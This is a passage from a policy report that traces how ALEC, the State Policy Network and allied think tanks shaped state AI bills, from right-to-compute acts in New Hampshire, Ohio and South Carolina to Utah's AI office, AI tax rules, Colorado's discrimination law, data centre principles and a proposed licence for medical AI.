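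The Palmetto Promise Institute, SPN's affiliate in South Carolina, called for a law like Montana's in August 2025. Boeh, a summer fellow there, wrote that "our friends at The Frontier Institute had a hand in the drafting" of Montana's bill. This is firmer evidence of the Montana think tank's role than most accounts offer. Boeh also wrote that Montana's law included human override mechanisms and annual reviews, but the legislature had removed both before passing it, and South Carolina's bill contains neither.

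| | New Hampshire HB 1124 | Ohio HB 392 | South Carolina H. 4657 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | January 2026 | July 2025 | January 2026 |
| Closest earlier text | ALEC's model | Montana's law, loosely | Montana's law |
| Covers acts of the legislature | Yes | No, at least not directly | Yes |
| Risk management duty for AI in critical infrastructure | No | Yes | Yes |
| Last known action | Senate chose interim study, May 2026 | House committee approved an amended text, June 2026 | Referral to a House committee, January 2026 |

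The Ohio committee held five hearings before it approved the bill. FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* gives the approval date as 10 June 2026. One of the committee's amendments limited compelling interests to those "in protecting the public", the phrase that Montana and ALEC use. The full House had still not voted by late November, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392*. The General Assembly's two-year term ends with the year, so the bill would lapse unless both chambers passed it in December.

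South Carolina's bill never got a committee vote. After the regular session ended, LegiPlex's *South Carolina House Bill H4657* (2026) still showed no action since January. Supporters would need to file a new bill in 2027.

Gizmodo reported that a similar measure in Idaho had failed in committee and that South Dakota's legislators were considering one. The South Dakota measure had evidently not become law by April 2026, when ALEC Action told New Hampshire's senators that their state could be the second, after Montana, to enact such a law.

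### How the groups divided the work

SPN's main public contribution is an explainer on its website by Taylor Barkley and Bryce Chinault of the Abundance Institute, an SPN partner. The explainer sets out what a right to compute law should contain, links to the bills in each state, and credits "the work of Tanner Avery and the team at Frontier Institute" for Montana's law. It doesn't mention ALEC, although Barkley had cited ALEC's model in an earlier article for the James Madison Institute. ALEC's testimony and ALEC Action's letter don't mention SPN or its think tanks either.

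SPN's state affiliates argued for these bills in their own states. Greg Lawson of the Buckeye Institute, SPN's affiliate in Ohio, testified for HB 392 in October 2025, on the same day as Barkley. His written testimony, *Positioning Ohio as a National Leader in AI* (Lawson 2025), is labeled "Interested Party Testimony", the category for witnesses who take no side. The House listed him as a proponent, which fits better because the testimony praises the bill throughout.

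Other supporters in Ohio included the state's chamber of commerce, Americans for Prosperity, the R Street Institute and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, the group behind the 2024 ALEC broadband proposal. The Abundance Institute's *Support for H.B. 392* (2025), a letter to the Ohio committee, is also on the website of the Mackinac Center, SPN's Michigan affiliate. ALEC does not appear on the witness list.

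ALEC concentrated on spreading its template, the Right to Compute Act, which it named one of its "Essential Policy Solutions for 2026" and recommended in a guide to AI policy for the states. In New Hampshire, ALEC and ALEC Action also campaigned for a specific bill, whose wording resembles the template. In Ohio and South Carolina, where SPN affiliates were more visible advocates than ALEC, the bills' wording appears to come from Montana.

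### Whom the bills would help

Supporters present the right to compute as a protection for everyone who uses a computer. Barkley and Chinault imagine a family that needs special approval to run a powerful home server, and a startup that cannot release software until it gets a licence. They stress that existing law would still apply, so a driver who breaks a traffic rule while using Google Maps would still have broken it. They answer the objection that constitutions already protect property and speech by arguing that legislators should state an implicit right clearly once a new technology becomes a target for regulation.

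One of Barkley and Chinault's real examples is California's SB 1047, a proposal to regulate AI models above a certain amount of computing power. They concede that its thresholds "were meant to target only the largest developers", but argue that the bill would have made lower thresholds easier to adopt later. Colorado's AI law supports their argument better because, by their account, it imposes compliance duties on small businesses that only use AI.

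Critics compare the bills to right-to-work laws, whose supporters also present them as protections for individuals. According to Gizmodo, they warn that the bills could mainly benefit large corporations by making it harder for states and cities to regulate AI projects. Some of the supporters' testimony is consistent with this warning. Lawson told Ohio's legislators that the state had a "golden opportunity" to attract data centres, and that HB 392 would help by preventing a "patchwork" of local rules. Lawson also said data centre investment accounted for 92% of US economic growth, but the article that figure came from covered only the first half of 2025.

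The Reason Foundation's *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025) objected to the bill's exception for public nuisances. Reason, a libertarian think tank, feared that "hostile localities" would use the exception to extract money from data centres after companies had built them. It also wanted the exception for harmful AI-generated content to make clear that the state should punish the person who misuses a model rather than the company that makes it. The committee kept both exceptions and did not specify in its text who is responsible for harmful content.

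All three bills have exceptions that let government act against nuisances from data centres, which counts against the claim that the bills simply shield them. Ohio's exception refers only to "remediating" nuisances, however, which may not cover preventing them. The bills also protect small companies and individuals on the same terms as large ones, and the first company to sue under Montana's law was founded in Missoula. Still, whatever the bills' purpose, companies that build or expand data centres have the most to gain in the near term, because few governments restrict what people do with a laptop, while many want to control where data centres go.

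Gizmodo connects the bills to the public backlash against data centres, noting that they appeared as the largest technology companies were racing to build and as Google and Microsoft withdrew projects in Wisconsin and Indiana after local opposition. The timing gives critics a reason to suspect the bills' purpose, but it does not show that the backlash has defeated any of them. In Ohio, the only witness to register as an opponent was from the Alliance for the Great Lakes, an environmental group, and the committee approved the bill.

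## Other technology models, from city broadband to AI

*State AI Policy Toolkit* (Morabito, 2026) recommends seven ALEC models on AI to legislators. The Right to Compute Act and one other began as state laws, and an outside advocacy group drafted a third. ALEC wrote models on technology long before AI. An old one on city-run internet service is closer to the process critics usually have in mind, in which ALEC adopts a model and a legislature later passes something like it.

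### City-run broadband

ALEC created its model law on municipal broadband in 2002. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the model makes it "difficult, if not impossible" for cities to build their own networks. City networks would compete with Comcast, Time Warner Cable, Verizon and AT&T. All four companies gave money to ALEC, and some of their executives held leadership posts there. By 2015 about 20 states had banned or heavily restricted city networks, and many of their laws had provisions like ALEC's.

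North Carolina passed its version, HB 129, in 2011. The center set six of its provisions beside ALEC's and called them "nearly identical".

| Subject | North Carolina's HB 129 | ALEC's 2002 model |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Service only within city limits | Service only to subscribers who live within city boundaries |
| Prices | At least the cost of the service, plus the taxes and fees a private company would pay | Much the same |
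| Subsidies | None from the city's other services or revenue | None from taxes, other services or cheap city loans |
| Other laws | All rules that apply to private providers | Named federal laws, plus state laws and rules |
| Public hearings | Two, at least 30 days apart | Two, at least seven days apart |
| Referendum | The city must hold one | The city's legislative body may call one |

The rules are very similar but worded differently. In the passages the center quotes, the two texts never share more than six words in a row, and the longest matches are stock phrases such as "newspaper of general circulation in the". Software that looks for copied text could easily miss the similarity. The list of restrictions is too specific to be a coincidence, but companies that supported ALEC could also have taken the list directly to legislators.

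Bartlett Cleland, an ALEC member from a Texas think tank, defended referendums as "good government" because they give residents a say. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) saw North Carolina's restrictions as barriers to competition. It objected that city networks had to follow the rules for private companies while also following those for public bodies, such as open records laws. It also thought the hearings could expose a city's business plans to its private rivals. In February 2015, the FCC voted to override North Carolina's law and a similar one in Tennessee, as the cities of Wilson and Chattanooga had requested.

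Tennessee sued, and in August 2016 a federal appeals court struck down the override, ruling that Congress had not clearly given the FCC power to intervene between a state and its cities. The court did not decide whether the restrictions were good policy. The FCC let the ruling stand, so both states kept their laws.

### Utah's AI office

With Utah's SB 149, the state law came before the ALEC model. The legislature passed the bill unanimously, and Governor Spencer Cox signed it in March 2024. ALEC (2024) says the law "later inspired" its Model State Artificial Intelligence Act.

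The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in the state's Department of Commerce. The office runs a research programme called a "learning laboratory". It chooses a topic, invites companies working on that topic to take part, and recommends legislation based on what it learns.

A company in the laboratory can also apply for a regulatory mitigation agreement, which relaxes some state rules while the company tests an AI product. The agreement can reduce fines, give the company time to fix a violation before any penalty, or specify when it must compensate users. It also sets safeguards and limits, such as how many people may use the product and where. To qualify, the company must show that it has enough money and expertise and a plan to monitor the risks, and that the product could substantially benefit consumers. An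 agreement lasts up to 12 months and can be extended once for the same length. The company must still obey every rule the agreement does not change.

ALEC's *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* copies most of this almost word for word but moves the office from the commerce department to the attorney general. ALEC gives no reason for the move. Attorneys general often enforce consumer protection law, so the same official could agree to reduce a company's fines and later sue it. But an attorney general may know better than a commerce department which rules matter in practice.

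ALEC also added to the office's duties, requiring it to identify rules that hold back AI and list the state's existing AI regulations. State agencies may list the AI they use, along with its cost and any tests for bias. The office can also recommend new rules, but only to address harm that is "substantial, non-speculative, concrete, and redressable", which leaves little room for warnings about dangers that have not yet caused harm.

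The model leaves out Utah's duties for businesses. Under SB 149, a business had to tell customers who asked that they were dealing with generative AI, and members of licensed occupations had to say so without being asked. Each violation could bring a fine of up to $2,500. The law also barred businesses from blaming the AI as a defense against consumer protection claims. ALEC praised Utah's "reasonable transparency requirements", but its model has no equivalent. ALEC made a similar choice when it dropped Montana's risk management duty.

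SPN's affiliate in Utah, the Libertas Institute, had promoted a 2021 law that let companies in many industries test products under relaxed rules, so it already knew the idea behind SB 149. This does not show that Libertas helped write the bill. ALEC credits the sponsors, Senator Kirk Cullimore and Representative Jefferson Moss, and does not mention Libertas.

### Special taxes on AI

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which also brought the 2024 broadband proposal to ALEC, drafted the Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act. ALEC's public and private members voted for it in Indianapolis in July 2025, according to the alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025). As a national group, the alliance could belong to SPN as a partner but not as an affiliate. Its announcement does not mention SPN.

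The model names five kinds of tax that a state may not impose:

- a tax on the computing power used to develop or run AI;
- a sales tax on AI products that people use remotely, unless it applies equally to other software;
- an extra tax on AI subscriptions, beyond the tax on comparable software;
- a different tax on income from AI than on income from other digital services;
- a telecommunications tax on AI services, unless similar software is also subject to it.

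A final clause bars any other tax that meets the model's definition of discriminatory. Most of these rules compare AI with similar software, so a state could still tax AI companies the way it taxes other companies. The ban on taxing computing power has no such comparison.

Morabito cites a 2023 New York bill as an example of a tax to avoid. It would have put a surcharge on companies that replace workers with "machinery, artificial intelligence algorithms, or computer applications". This is a poor example, because the bill treats AI like any other machine, while the model mainly forbids taxes that treat AI differently. A state could probably adopt the model and still pass a bill like New York's. The model also contains no answer to the usual argument for such a tax, which is that governments lose revenue when a machine replaces someone who paid tax on wages.

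### Discrimination law and Colorado

ALEC's *Technology‑Neutral Anti‑Discrimination Clarification Act* confirms that illegal discrimination remains illegal when someone uses software to do it. The model bill would change little in most states, but a Colorado bill with the same name would have replaced that state's main AI law.

Colorado passed that law, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It was meant to make developers and business users of "high-risk" AI take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Businesses would have to assess the risks and notify the people affected. Governor Jared Polis signed the law but said he was worried about its effect on the technology industry.

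During a special session of the Colorado General Assembly in August 2025, before the law had taken effect, Senator Mark Baisley proposed the *Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act of 2026*. The bill would have replaced the law's text with a ban on "digital-assisted discrimination". Morabito says the bill "mirrors" ALEC's model. The shared title strongly suggests a common source, but Morabito does not say which text came first.

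Legislators postponed the date the existing law would take effect to 30 June 2026 instead of passing Baisley's bill. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) notes that Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court in April 2026.

Supporters of ALEC's approach argue that the law already forbids discrimination, so a state should punish it rather than regulate the tool. Morabito quotes Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as saying that "novel tools are not exempt from existing rules". He also argues that risk assessments cost small companies more, relative to their size, than they cost large competitors.

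The main weakness of relying on existing law is that it often depends on a complaint from the person harmed. A job applicant may never learn that a program rejected her, or how it treated other applicants. Colorado's notices and assessments were meant to reveal such problems. ALEC's model is also meant to avoid "imposing vicarious liability on technology developers", meaning liability for what their customers do. That is fair to a developer that had no part in the discrimination, but if the employer does not understand the program it bought, the applicant could struggle to hold either of them responsible.

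A state could take both approaches by confirming that its discrimination law covers AI and requiring businesses to tell people when AI helps to make a decision about them. Baisley's bill instead replaced one law with the other.

### Deepfakes and the toolkit's record

ALEC accepts new criminal penalties in some cases. Two of its 2023 models extend existing crimes to material made or altered with AI. One covers child sexual abuse material, and the other covers intimate images distributed without the subject's consent.

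Morabito cites a Ballotpedia finding that at least 46 states have enacted laws on one or both kinds of deepfake. This count is weak evidence of ALEC's influence, because the laws had wide support and some came before the models. Virginia, the toolkit's example, first acted in 2019. Congress passed a similar federal law in 2025.

The toolkit also says that "many states" have enacted or proposed legislation similar to its seven models. Its case studies are weak evidence that ALEC caused this. Montana and Utah passed their laws before ALEC had models on the same subjects, New York's bill is an example of what ALEC opposes, and Colorado's bill failed. None of the case studies identifies a law that a state took from an ALEC model.

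### Mental health chatbots and data centres

ALEC approved four technology models in July 2026. One would fund police work on online crimes against children. Another would stop state courts from enforcing foreign judgments that punish speech protected in the United States. The other two deal with mental health chatbots and data centres, and both include some new duties for companies.

Utah's learning laboratory studied mental health first, and its work led to a 2025 law, HB 452. According to the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board, that law requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, restricts marketing and bars the sale of users' data. Nevada went much further the same year by banning AI from providing mental health care, with fines of up to $15,000.

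ALEC's draft *Artificial Intelligence Mental Health Transparency and Accountability Act* is closer to Utah's law. A chatbot must tell users at the start that it is not human, and its supplier may not sell users' health information or conversations. The state can fine a supplier up to $2,000 for each knowing and wilful failure to disclose, but the draft sets no fine for selling users' data because its enforcement section covers only the disclosure duty.

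The draft also protects suppliers. They are liable for harm only if they act with gross negligence or wilful disregard for safety, which is much harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. Suppliers that register with the state, file a responsible use policy with it and follow that policy get a further defence against lawsuits. ALEC argues that heavier regulation would keep helpful tools from people who cannot find a therapist. The draft covers only products that suppliers "clearly and frequently" market for therapy or mental health. This leaves out many of the chatbots people use for support, because a general-purpose chatbot would not normally meet that test.

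ALEC's data centre model is a statement of principles rather than a bill. The draft *Digital Infrastructure & Ratepayer and Resource Protection Accord* opposes bans and moratoria, including temporary ones like Missoula County's. It would keep the rules for a project from changing once the developer has committed money and filed a site plan. It also recommends automatic approval if local officials miss a deadline.

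In return, data centres would pay for the power lines and other equipment they need, so that households' electricity bills do not rise to cover them. Regulators could demand financial guarantees in case a data centre closes early and leaves unpaid costs. Applicants might have to show that their water use would not harm neighbouring wells. The accord also opposes tax breaks for data centres that other businesses do not get. This is a concession, because many states use such breaks to attract data centres.

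In *Right-Wing Bill Mill Meeting Centers Voter Suppression, Protecting Data Centers*, Armiak (2026) of the Center for Media and Democracy presents the July agenda as a service to industry. This description fits the accord's rules on approvals better than its rules on costs. The technology industry was prominent at the meeting, where Meta demonstrated its AI-powered wearable devices and a speaker from Nvidia discussed the growth of AI. Armiak also lists the James Madison Institute, SPN's Florida affiliate, among the top sponsors. The sponsorship is a recent financial link between an SPN think tank and ALEC, but it does not show that the institute shaped either AI model.

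### A licence for medical AI

ALEC's members have not yet voted at the December 2026 summit, but ALEC's list of technology texts already includes several that were not among those approved in July. They cover AI in criminal justice, AI that helps officials review permit applications, and AI that treats patients. ALEC posts drafts before its task forces meet, so some of these are probably drafts for the summit.

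The text on treating patients is unusual for ALEC because it would create a new licence. An earlier draft, ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, would require one for any AI service that diagnoses or treats patients without human supervision. New licence holders would start in a supervised trial. The toolkit criticises mandatory licences for companies that develop AI language models, but this licence would let AI do work that states normally reserve for people licensed to practise medicine. Officials could narrow what the AI may do only with the support of two-thirds of an advisory board and substantial evidence of a risk to patients.

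The idea appears to come from the Cicero Institute, a Texas think tank founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale. Its *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) proposed the same new category, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider", in January, before ALEC's July meeting. Cicero argues that AI services can't be reimbursed without a licence, so their makers must charge patients directly or sell the technology to existing healthcare providers. ALEC did not list the draft among the models it approved in July. The text now on its list has the same title as the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), published in August.

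A bill from the Iowa Legislature uses the same category and the same abbreviation, AAASP. Since Cicero published its model before ALEC's July meeting, Iowa's legislators may well have taken the idea directly from Cicero.
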